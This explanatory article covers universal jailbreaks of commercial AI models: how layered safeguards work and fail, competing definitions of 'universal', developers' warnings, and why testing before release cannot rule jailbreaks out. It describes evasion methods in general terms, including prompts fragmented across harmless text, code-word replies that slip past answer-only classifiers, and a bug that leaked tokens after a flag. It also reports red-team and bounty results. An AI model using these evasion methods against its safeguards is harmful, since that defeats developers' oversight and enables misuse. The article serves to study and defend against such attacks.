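# Universal jailbreaks discovered after deployment: why developers warn of them and how they are patched

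## What is a universal jailbreak, and which safeguards does it defeat?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to give help that its developer's safeguards are meant to block. Many jailbreaks are narrow and unblock only one or a few specific behaviours. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across most or all of the harmful requests in a domain, such as hacking or chemical weapons, without being redesigned for each request. A well-known early example is "Do Anything Now", a block of text that dates from the launch of ChatGPT. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a brief from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, a user could attach it to almost any forbidden question, whether about cyberattacks, biological weapons or sexual content, and get an answer.

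Commercial models are much harder to break now, but their developers do not call them unbreakable. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the post that launched those two models in June, that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible. A month later, OpenAI gave much the same warning in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its new models. How worrying these warnings are depends on which safeguards a jailbreak has to get past and how much it has to unblock to count as universal.

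### One harmful request, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks a model to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Anthropic lists ransomware among the uses that Claude Fable 5's safeguards should always block, because it is far more useful to attackers than to defenders.

One obstacle is the model's own training. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a plainly worded request for ransomware will usually fail. But the model can fail to refuse the same request when it is wrapped in enough other text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Claude model with no other protection refused 14% of a set of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. Training has since improved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared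 with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies ran different tests, so the 14% and 91.5% figures aren't directly comparable. Even at 91.5%, about one attempt in twelve gets past the training, so training alone is not much of a barrier to someone who can keep trying.

So developers add classifiers, smaller automated systems that detect and block harmful content. One kind reads the user's prompt. Sharma and colleagues built theirs from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. A language model turned the list into thousands of example requests, which the team then translated, rephrased and rewrote in known jailbreak styles so that the classifier would learn to recognise disguised requests about forbidden topics. But a prompt classifier can only catch harm that shows in the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026)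 describes attackers who split a request into fragments and scattered them through harmless material, so that no single part looked alarming.

Another classifier checks the answer while the model is writing it. At each token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate crosses a threshold. Users can therefore read along as the model writes, but the system can't take back text they have already seen. The safeguard also depends on the software around the classifier. When Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to attack an early version of their system, one attack looked universal until the team traced it to a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

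A classifier that reads only the answer can miss harmful content if the user has gotten the model to reply in code words, because the reply may look harmless without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore had one classifier read the prompt and answer together, which took about 50% more computing than the older pair of classifiers. They then added a probe so that the whole system needs little computing. The probe is a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes anyway as it writes. It runs on all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a full classifier. OpenAI uses a similar design in the larger GPT-5.6 models, where a suspicious pattern in the activations pauses the answer until a separate check determines whether the content is harmful.

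At launch, when Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request, the system told the user and passed the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, instead of refusing outright. Anthropic found that Fable 5 with its classifiers on therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks.

A second check adds less protection when it misses the same cases as the first. OpenAI published catch rates for GPT-5.6 on a deliberately difficult set of conversations. In biology, the check on prompts caught 87.7%, the check on answers caught 89.7%, and the system overall caught 94.8%. In cybersecurity, the figures were 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%. If the two cybersecurity checks failed independently, and the system counts a case as caught when either one fires, together they should catch about 95%. They catch barely more than the answer check does alone, so it seems that both checks miss mostly the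 same cases, and counting layers would overstate how much protection this system provides.

In the last layer, developers search logs for misuse after the user has received the answer. Logs can reveal patterns that no single exchange shows, such as an attack spread over many requests, so Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the system asks Claude to briefly assess the conversation after each reply. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger, more expensive classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, and it also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it does not reflect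 jailbreaks that both miss. Log review comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it can get an account restricted or banned before the user has collected the rest.

Access rules are a somewhat different kind of safeguard. Anthropic sells its top model in two forms, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the current pair. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

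A universal jailbreak defeats both the refusal training and the classifiers across a whole domain, but it does not automatically defeat log review or account bans. Anthropic relies on this in its strategy of defence in depth, which layers several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker must get past all of them. The company's stated aim is to make any remaining universal jailbreak slow and difficult enough that staff notice it before anyone uses it at scale.

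### The safety margin

Ransomware is an easy case to classify. Most security work is harder, because defenders and attackers do many of the same things. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as ransomware or sabotage of a power grid;
- high-risk dual use, such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), which professional testers also do;
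- low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other available tools find already;
- benign work, such as debugging.

A classifier that blocked only the first two groups would sometimes misclassify a dangerous request near the boundary and let it through. Anthropic therefore sets the boundary further out, so that the classifier also blocks a safety margin of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains this margin with a picture of five rows, each running from benign requests to harmful ones.

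- Row A shows a normal margin. The classifier blocks harmful and ambiguous requests, plus a thin strip of probably benign ones.
- Row B shows the wider margin that Anthropic chose for Fable 5. More harmless requests fail, and fewer harmful ones slip through.
- Row C is a minor jailbreak. The user gets something the classifier should have blocked, but it lies inside the margin and is very unlikely to be harmful.
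- Row D is a narrow harmful jailbreak, which reaches one specific dangerous behaviour.
- Row E is a universal jailbreak, which opens an entire class of them.

Row C matters most for understanding news about jailbreaks. A researcher can truthfully report bypassing a model's safeguards without having obtained anything dangerous, and the wider the margin, the more bypasses will be of this kind. Anthropic placed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 in row C. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and four days earlier CNAS had described the severity of the most prominent jailbreak as contested.

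Because of this margin, the safeguards also block harmless requests from honest users. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards fired in less than 5% of sessions on average, and they covered most questions about biology and chemistry. In August, Anthropic redrew the biology boundary so that far fewer benign requests were blocked. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) put the reduction in blocks at about 85%. For Fable 5.1, which is more capable at hacking, Anthropic again chose a wide cybersecurity margin, though with fewer false positives (harmless requests blocked by mistake) than Fable 5 had at launch.

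The picture simplifies by putting every request at a fixed point between safe and harmful. Anthropic itself says that legitimate and criminal exploit-writing differ mainly in who is asking and with whose permission, and a classifier often cannot determine either from the text.

### How broad is "universal"?

Developers and analysts agree that a universal jailbreak works broadly, but they differ on how broadly. Sharma and colleagues required a method to work reliably on "the vast majority" of queries in one domain and to yield detailed, specific answers. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues cited that definition but shortened it to "a majority of target queries". In a footnote to its launch post of 9 June 2026, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as anything that lets a user deal with the model as if it had no safeguards. Three days later, in its *Statement on the US government directive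 to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic instead used the test of whether a method unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. OpenAI asks whether a method succeeds across many prohibited requests without a redesign for each. CNAS asks whether the same added text works on many requests, possibly in unrelated domains, and calls a jailbreak non-universal if it works on only one prompt or a few.

OpenAI also pays outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks in biology, where it sets a stricter standard. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* required a single prompt to get all five test questions answered from a clean chat. OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent in July and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

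These differences can decide whether an attack counts as universal. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, gave their testers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an answer as a success if it earned at least half the marks that a model without safeguards would earn on the same question. An attack that used the same prompt each time and succeeded on six of the eight might count as universal under one definition but not another.

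| Definition | What it requires | Is six out of eight universal? |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, wording | A majority of target queries in one domain | Yes |
| Cunningham and colleagues, headline result | All eight questions | No |
| Sharma and colleagues | The vast majority of queries in a domain, in detail | Arguable |
| Anthropic, 12 June statement | A wide range of capabilities (written about hacking) | Depends how varied the six are |
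| Anthropic, launch footnote | The model behaves as if it had no safeguards | No |
| OpenAI, system card | Many prohibited requests, no redesign | Probably |
| OpenAI, bounty rules | One prompt answers every question | No |
| CNAS | Many requests, even across domains | Probably |

Cunningham and colleagues reported that no one found a universal jailbreak in their final system, meaning that no attack got answers to all eight questions. One attack did get answers to more than five. They classified it as a "high-risk vulnerability", though it seems to qualify as universal under the wording of their own footnote. Their claim is accurate by the eight-question standard, but a reader who sees only "no universal jailbreak found" will probably think the system was safer than the testers found it to be.

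The definitions also differ on what counts as the "one method". For CNAS, it is a piece of text. Sharma and colleagues allow an automated procedure, and Anthropic's footnote allows a script or a software harness, which might write a new prompt for each question. In its 2025 bounty for GPT-5, OpenAI offered $25,000 for one prompt that got answers to all ten questions and $10,000 to a team that did so with several prompts. The distinction helps measure how badly the safeguards failed, but someone building a weapon would have the same ten answers either way.

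A jailbreak can get a model to answer but make its answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 using a test of graduate-level science, and its score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and to 32.3% under the other. This drop in quality can limit the harm a jailbreak does, but it doesn't always happen. The best universal jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search found for GPT-5.6 Sol barely affected the model's performance. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

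### Why breadth matters

These definitions all emphasize breadth because the harms that developers fear most take many steps. Sharma and colleagues consider a person with no scientific training who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon. They argue that a model gives this person real uplift (ability beyond what other available tools already allow) only if its answers are detailed, cover the vast majority of the points where the novice would otherwise get stuck, and are reliable, because a novice cannot check them. A narrow jailbreak lacks this coverage, so it might explain one stage of the work but not the next.

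OpenAI makes a similar argument about hacking, where the model acts as an agent, running commands and reacting to the results. Serious help with hacking takes "dozens to hundreds" of turns, and OpenAI argues that if every turn needed its own jailbreak, the model would perform worse and the attacker's costs would rise exponentially.

Whether that holds depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose an attack needs twenty requests and a method works on any given request three times in four. The chance of getting through all twenty without a failure is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. With a method that works 99 times in 100, it is about 82%. If one failure ends the attempt, difficulty grows exponentially with the number of steps, and a modest gain in breadth helps the attacker a great deal. If the attacker can simply repeat a failed step, the same twenty steps take about 27 tries at three in four,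 which is little deterrent. Log review and account bans help by giving failures consequences, since every blocked attempt leaves a trace. Retrying doesn't help when the failure is systematic. An attacker whose method never works on two of eight questions still lacks those two answers after a hundred tries, and has to find another jailbreak or another source.

A fully universal jailbreak removes that obstacle. Sharma and colleagues write that it would "effectively convert models into variants without any safeguards". The British AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives an idea of what such a variant can do. Evaluators switched off the models' cyber safeguards and had them attack a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI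 released in November, broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. No security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so a real company might well fare better. But because the model carried out every step itself, an attacker with a jailbreak that worked throughout would not need to understand any of them.

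A narrow jailbreak can also cause serious harm. If it revealed a previously unknown flaw in software running on millions of machines, that single answer would be valuable to an attacker. Anthropic's draft severity scale lets reviewers raise a narrow jailbreak's grade for that reason.

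## Why do developers warn that one will be found after release?

Anthropic and OpenAI warn of universal jailbreaks because they don't think any existing safeguard can rule them out, and they have decided to release their models anyway. They argue that although a developer can't stop every jailbreak, a model is safe enough to release if the developer can keep most jailbreaks narrow, make the broad ones hard to find, and catch the attackers who find them.

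### What the developers have said

The warnings differ in strength, even when they come from the same company. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said only that it probably couldn't prevent universal jailbreaks completely. Three days later, the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals' access to the model because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic responded that it was "likely that universal jailbreaks will eventually be found", and that it had said so clearly at launch. This slightly overstated the launch post, which had implied it but not said it so plainly. On 30 June, Anthropic predicted that people would find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones in its models. It made no prediction about universal jailbreaks, but said that nobody had yet found one for Fable 5 and that experts were still looking.

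OpenAI's warnings also grew stronger over the summer. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, OpenAI wrote that no single safeguard is enough against a determined attacker. It added that no evaluation can cover every multi-step attack, so it had set up a rapid process for dealing with newly discovered jailbreaks. In the system card two weeks later, OpenAI called jailbreaks "endemic" and wrote that some universal ones probably "will exist for any model". A jailbreak can exist without anyone finding it, but according to the same card, the British AI Security Institute had already found universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing and expected further testing to find similar ones.

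GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is the first model that the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on its risk scale. Yet OpenAI's launch summary, *Safety overview* (2026), contains no warning that anyone will find a universal jailbreak. It describes Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the same claim. Neither the overview nor the card's opening mentions that OpenAI had described the problem as endemic two months earlier. *Path to Astra*, published two days before the launch, has no explicit warning either, but in it OpenAI promised to investigate new findings around the clock, which suggests that it expected some.

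Google, Amazon and Microsoft have joined Anthropic in drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which would be of little use if the companies expected to prevent them all.

### From preventing jailbreaks to making them expensive

The 2023 paper *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* described universal jailbreaks before developers issued these warnings. While Fable 5 was offline in June, the software developer and blogger Simon Willison wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with the paper's attacks. The most relevant work he could point to was Anthropic's classifiers.

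Anthropic particularly wanted to know whether its first classifiers could prevent universal jailbreaks, and in January 2026 it wrote that they "came close." The classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but a participant in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, still found a universal jailbreak. The classifiers also raised computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse slightly more harmless questions. The next version was cheaper to run, so better protection doesn't always cost more. But for Fable 5, Anthropic chose to block more harmless requests to catch more harmful ones.

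In April 2026, Anthropic gave a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of security defenders and makers of critical software. It hoped to offer models of that class to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough to "reliably prevent misuse". Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, saying in one post that its safeguards were robust enough for release but probably couldn't stop every universal jailbreak. Both can be true only if a developer can prevent misuse without preventing every jailbreak.

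In its 12 June statement, Anthropic says it aims for a model whose jailbreaks are either narrow or, if universal, take extensive resources to produce, and that it relies on monitoring to shut down successful attacks quickly. It expects narrow jailbreaks to be common, but most of them should reach only the safety margin or a single harmful behaviour. Few attackers should have the resources to produce a universal jailbreak, and monitoring should catch those who do before they do much with it.

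OpenAI similarly wants attackers to need "considerable time and effort" to find a universal jailbreak, and forbidden hacking to be "more difficult, uncertain, and detectable". It also relies on severe harm requiring many steps, because an attacker has to get past the safeguards at each one.

Anthropic compares jailbreaks to software flaws, which no program is entirely free of. People accept imperfect software partly because its makers can usually repair it, so the comparison makes release seem reasonable. But Anthropic notes in a footnote that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. This weakens the comparison as an argument for release, which relies most on developers being able to repair flaws.

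### What has to be true for the argument to work

The argument relies on universal jailbreaks being expensive to find, but attackers only have to pay that cost once. If a team spends $100,000 finding a method and then posts it online, the next person can use it for almost nothing. Anthropic's draft severity scale accounts for this by rating how easily an attacker can obtain a technique separately from how much work it takes to use, and it gives a public technique the full score for ease of access. A high cost of discovery therefore protects the model only while the finder keeps the method private. Once the method is public, others can use it until the developer blocks it. The cost also does little to stop attackers who can afford it. Anthropic expects criminals who could profit from cyberattacks to be motivated to break its safeguards, and it worries about well-resourced groups seeking help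 with dangerous biology.

Defenders also have to find the important jailbreaks before attackers do. Anthropic states this as an aim, and OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that run AI models) to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which is about 80 years of work for a single chip. But defenders have to do this many times. If they have a 90% chance of finding any given universal jailbreak first, and there are ten to find, they will find all ten first only about 35% of the time (0.9^10), assuming the ten outcomes are independent. The odds would be better if one fix blocked several related jailbreaks, and worse if attackers concentrated on methods that the defenders' tools tend to miss.

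When attackers get past the safeguards, monitoring has to catch them before they do harm. That is most plausible for biological weapons. OpenAI thinks an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps, which frequent refusals or a ban would disrupt. Hacking may leave less time to react, because a model can carry out many of the steps by itself. OpenAI reported that in the British institute's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 7 of 10 attempts. Thirty days of logs would help investigators work out how such an attack happened, but only a system that reacts during the attack could stop it. A ban would also come too late if the attacker wanted just one valuable answer.

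The developer also has to be able to fix what it finds. Under Anthropic's severity scale, reviewers may raise the grade of a jailbreak that has "no near-term mitigation" because it exploits a fundamental capability of the model and will take a long time to patch. Finding such a jailbreak early helps only if the developer is prepared to restrict or withdraw the model until a fix exists.

Finally, the remaining risk has to be worth taking. Anthropic argues that its layered safeguards bring Fable 5's risks down to a level "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed". But Fable 5 was more capable than any model Anthropic had previously released to the public, so a successful jailbreak could do more damage. If misuse could do five times as much damage, it would have to succeed one-fifth as often for the overall risk to be the same.

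Anthropic has evidence that jailbreaks became rarer. Its automated attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8, according to SC Media. That is roughly a tenfold drop, though Anthropic described the tasks as mostly simple and unlike real hacking. If the drop carried over to real misuse, a jailbroken Fable 5 could do up to about ten times as much damage as a jailbroken Opus 4.8 without raising the overall risk. Anthropic's statement doesn't estimate how much more damage Fable 5 could do, so readers can't check the claim that the risks are comparable. The comparison also assumes that the risk from existing models is acceptable, and each new model adds to that risk.

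OpenAI puts more weight on benefits. In July, it argued that broad access to AI for cybersecurity was a net positive because models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks on well-protected targets by themselves. Defenders could strengthen their systems while this remained true, although OpenAI warned that the opportunity might narrow.

It narrowed within two months. OpenAI concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In one assessment, the model built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a single file, so OpenAI could not reuse its July argument to justify releasing Astra. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and at first limited access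 for advanced security work to a small group of testers. The same jailbreak rate creates more risk as models become more dangerous.

### Other reasons to warn

Developers also have commercial and political reasons to lower expectations. Customers bear much of the burden of the safeguards, including having harmless requests blocked. Anthropic admits that its 30-day data retention "carries real costs for us with customers". Warning customers that new jailbreaks will appear helps to justify the retention, since the company uses the data to study and block those jailbreaks.

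The warning also suits a company that wants to release quickly. At the launch, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards might block some benign requests at first, but that it wanted to make the model generally available safely "as soon as we could". It planned to keep improving the safeguards after release. Users who have heard that the safeguards are still changing may be more patient with mistakes than users who expect a finished product.

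Developers' warnings are also meant for governments, since officials who believe that safeguards are supposed to be unbreakable may see a single jailbreak as a broken promise. Anthropic cited its earlier warning when it objected to the June order, and later complained that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. Officials' expectations did seem unclear. According to a news report that Willison quoted, one way for Fable 5 to return was for Anthropic to make sure that nobody could jailbreak its models, though this might be impossible. Otherwise, a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested, the solution might simply be a change of attitude.

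Legal exposure may be another motive, though Anthropic didn't mention it in its June statements. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the June order as the first known American use of export controls of its kind, so developers had little precedent for judging what consequences they might face after a jailbreak. A public warning could help a company show in court that it had been open about the limits of its safeguards, but it could also help someone who had been harmed show that the company foresaw the danger. It isn't obvious which effect would matter more.

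These motives don't make the warning untrue. The British institute has no product to sell, and its tests of GPT-5.6 support what OpenAI said. But the motives do give both companies a reason to prefer broad warnings that they can't easily be held to.

### Does a warning excuse the release?

Critics can object that if a company knows people can break its safeguards, saying so in advance doesn't protect anyone an attacker later harms. People outside the company never agreed to take the risk, and most of them will never read a system card.

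GPT-5.6 is the best example for this objection. The British institute often needed only hours to develop its universal jailbreaks, even though OpenAI aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort. Some of the jailbreaks kept working throughout long hacking tasks, and they seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks the institute had reported, then released the model while the institute still expected to find similar ones.

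According to OpenAI's card, the institute's testers had advantages that real attackers lack. They could read the reasoning of the system that checks for harmful content and the exact wording of its rules, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Without this access, attackers could take much longer to do what took the institute hours. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much longer, so it's difficult to know how far this answers the objection. Attackers also risk losing their accounts, and OpenAI reserves the most sensitive capabilities for users it has vetted. Finding a universal jailbreak in testing therefore doesn't show that a real attack would succeed, but jailbreak tests don't measure how much these other safeguards help.

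Anthropic's main reply is that a ban on any model with a known jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. This is a persuasive answer to people who demand perfect safeguards, since every current model would fail, but it doesn't answer people who ask for less. A regulator could, for example, bar the public release of a model while outside experts can still find a universal jailbreak within a day. GPT-5.6 might well have failed that test in July. Fable 5 might have passed it in June, because about 100,000 attempts in a public bounty had produced no universal jailbreak, although the British institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. Such a standard would separate stronger safeguards from weaker ones without stopping every release.

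Developers can also release a model to a limited group first. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview within a small group for two months before it launched Fable 5. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the US government's request, but it objected to making such limits the norm because they keep the best tools from ordinary users and from people who defend computer systems. The harm to defenders is serious if attackers will soon have similar models from elsewhere, since defenders would lose time they need for repairs. It is a weaker reason for opening a model to everyone if a vetting programme can reach most of the defenders who need it.

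The disagreement is therefore largely about how much wider access helps defenders, and how much it helps attackers who would otherwise have used a weaker model. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published figures for these effects in its launch warnings. Both have worked to reduce the danger, which counts against the idea that they use the warning as a substitute for safeguards. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch, and OpenAI reported that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models.

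The warnings are also hard to prove wrong. When a researcher claimed in June to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the model's core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. That distinction is reasonable, but if the company expects narrow jailbreaks and has also predicted universal ones, it can describe almost any discovery as something it planned for.

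The stated goal is easier to test than the warning that a universal jailbreak will be found. Anthropic's strategy would have failed if someone found a universal jailbreak with little effort, or used one at scale before the company noticed. Developers could let outsiders check this by publishing how many hours each universal jailbreak took to find, what access the finder had, and how long any attacker used it before monitoring caught them. OpenAI's account of the British tests describes the access and gives a rough idea of the hours. It can't show how quickly OpenAI would catch a real attacker, because the institute had the company's permission to test.

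## Why can testing before release not rule one out?

When testers find no universal jailbreak, the developer learns only that those testers couldn't find one in the time they had. Attackers could still find one after release, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of r per hour, and what happens in one hour doesn't affect the next. The chance that T hours of testing turn up nothing is then exp(−r × T). If the rate is high, a clean test is unlikely, so a clean test is evidence against high rates. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the one for which

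exp(−r × T) = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives r × T = 2.996, so the upper bound on the rate is about 3/T per hour. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 1,000 hours of testing with no finds, the upper bound is 0.003 finds per hour, or one every 333 hours. If the public then spends 10,000 hours attacking the released model, that rate would yield about 30 finds, though several might be the same jailbreak. Thirty is the worst case that the test leaves open, and the true number could be zero. But the test can easily miss lower rates too. At 0.0007 finds per hour, 1,000 hours of testing would find nothing about half the time, and the public would still make about seven finds.

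A developer would need far more testing to be confident that the public won't find a universal jailbreak. Suppose it wants at most a 5% chance that 10,000 hours of public attacks will find one. The rate of discovery would have to be below about 0.000005 per hour, and establishing that takes about 580,000 hours of testing without finding one, or almost 300 years of full-time work for one person. To stay within that 5% limit, the developer has to test for about 58 times as long as the public will attack, however long that is. OpenAI's 700,000 hours of GPU time don't meet this standard, because an hour of computing isn't equivalent to an hour of expert work and the search did find universal jailbreaks.

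### Not all hours are alike

The formula treats every hour of testing as equal, but testers differ widely in skill. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, measured the difference in July 2026. It tried random combinations of known jailbreak techniques on several models, then had one experienced tester choose combinations from the same set of techniques (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). Against Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random combinations were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%. A rate measured on one group of testers can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more for another.

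The formula also holds only if a tester is as likely to succeed in the first minute as in the fiftieth hour, which isn't true of complex attacks. If building a universal jailbreak takes 20 hours of continuous work, 500 people who each try for two hours will log 1,000 hours but have no real chance of success. Ten people who each spend 100 hours would log the same total and have a much better chance.

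Attackers can also automate their attempts, so hours are a poor measure of effort. They learn from each other too. Timm and colleagues took most of their techniques from published papers, code repositories and public forums, then adapted them because they expected developers to have blocked the exact prompts circulating. Someone who starts in the sixth month after release can build on everything posted by then, but the formula gives them the same odds as someone who started on the first day.

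Developers also have to choose a defence before release, and attackers can then study it for as long as it stays in place. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk about the British AI Security Institute's testing, Davies said that over two years his team had responded to each improvement in safeguards with more sophisticated attacks. He expected determined attackers to keep making their attacks more complex.

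Some skilled people may never take part in the official tests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that strict confidentiality agreements deter capable testers. They quote a forum user who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". A few forum comments can't show how many people stay away, but a bounty in which no one finds a universal jailbreak doesn't show whether those people could have found one.

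Other differences favour the developer. Real attackers risk losing their accounts, most are less skilled than professional testers, and the developer can patch a jailbreak once it learns of it. The true number of finds could therefore be well below what the formula allows. The formula gives the uncertainty for identical testers and attackers. Because the two groups differ, the real uncertainty is larger in both directions.

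### What testers found in Fable 5

Anthropic had several groups attack Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards before the June launch and published the results in its *System Card* (2026). The testers had to get the model to complete tasks such as exploiting a software flaw, writing ransomware or breaking into a system. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not the tasks' difficulty.

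Most of the testing hours that produced no universal jailbreak came from a public bug bounty that Anthropic ran with the security company Gray Swan. By 5 June, participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took on the order of 1,000 hours. Two attacks succeeded on single tasks, both among the simpler and less clearly harmful ones. The average was about 36 seconds per attempt, so much of the testing may have consisted of quick tries, although participants could also have made many attempts during one long effort.

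These participants were attacking Claude Opus 4.8 with the same classifier as Fable 5 and a similar probe, not Fable 5 itself. A smaller private contest on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded on even a single task. Applied to attempts instead of hours, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 successes per 100,000 attempts in the public contest and 150 per 100,000 in the private one, so the limit is fifty times higher for Fable 5 itself.

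Anthropic lists other reasons for caution. Participants had no access to the API, which lets software send requests to a model, so they couldn't automate their attacks heavily. They also couldn't rewind a conversation after a block and try a different step. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which completed about 5% of the tasks on Fable 5, could rewind and could continue for up to 400 turns.

The British institute got further than the bounty hunters. Anthropic gave it the final launch version of the safeguards, and within a few hours its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about offensive hacking, including finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task that involved using tools. They couldn't yet get it to complete long tasks reliably, and they were still working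 on the attack when Anthropic released the model.

According to CNAS, the institute developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to agentic work within days. This summary matches the card but omits that the extended jailbreak worked only some of the time and did not work for complete long tasks. Someone who read only the summary could easily conclude that the institute had broken Fable 5's safeguards entirely.

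The institute's progress is consistent with the clean bounty. In the card, Anthropic reserves "universal" for jailbreaks that unblock most or all cyber tasks at once, so a method that gets single questions answered but fails partway through a long task doesn't qualify. The institute's first jailbreak might have counted under a looser definition, such as the one CNAS uses. The institute also had specialists, automated tools and access to the real safeguards, while most bounty hunters had none of these.

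Long tasks are harder to jailbreak partly because the classifiers get many chances to flag them. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on exploit-building tasks without a jailbreak, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns.

Other testers' results depended heavily on whether their attacks were new. One partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful questions about hacking, and Fable 5 answered none of the questions. The British institute got answers to the same general kind of question within hours by developing its own jailbreak. The company 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying established techniques on a ransomware task and failed. Trajectory Labs exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser using Opus 4.8 with Fable-style safeguards. It had developed the attack against an earlier version of the safeguards and took five days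 to adapt it to the launch version.

New attack methods can also appear soon after a test that finds no universal jailbreak. In January 2026, Anthropic reported no universal jailbreak of an earlier system after more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. The next month, according to CNAS, the British institute developed an attack method that made jailbreaks easier to discover. The method needs only black-box access, meaning that the attacker can send prompts and see the replies. But Trajectory Labs spent roughly five days applying it to the Fable-style safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, though it got some answers to single questions.

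Anthropic limited its claim to what this evidence could support. It wrote that it expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but not to be perfectly robust. The results before launch are consistent with that for long hacking tasks, but for single questions the safeguards lasted a few hours. The institute had been testing for only two or three days when Anthropic published the card, so the launch results don't show whether the safeguards would have held for much longer.

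### The British institute's record

Britain's AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. These jailbreaks produced forbidden answers that were nearly as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards.

The work had become much harder, at least for some models. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. On the older one, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack. On the newer one, the institute had to develop a new universal jailbreak, which took more than seven hours of expert time, roughly 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

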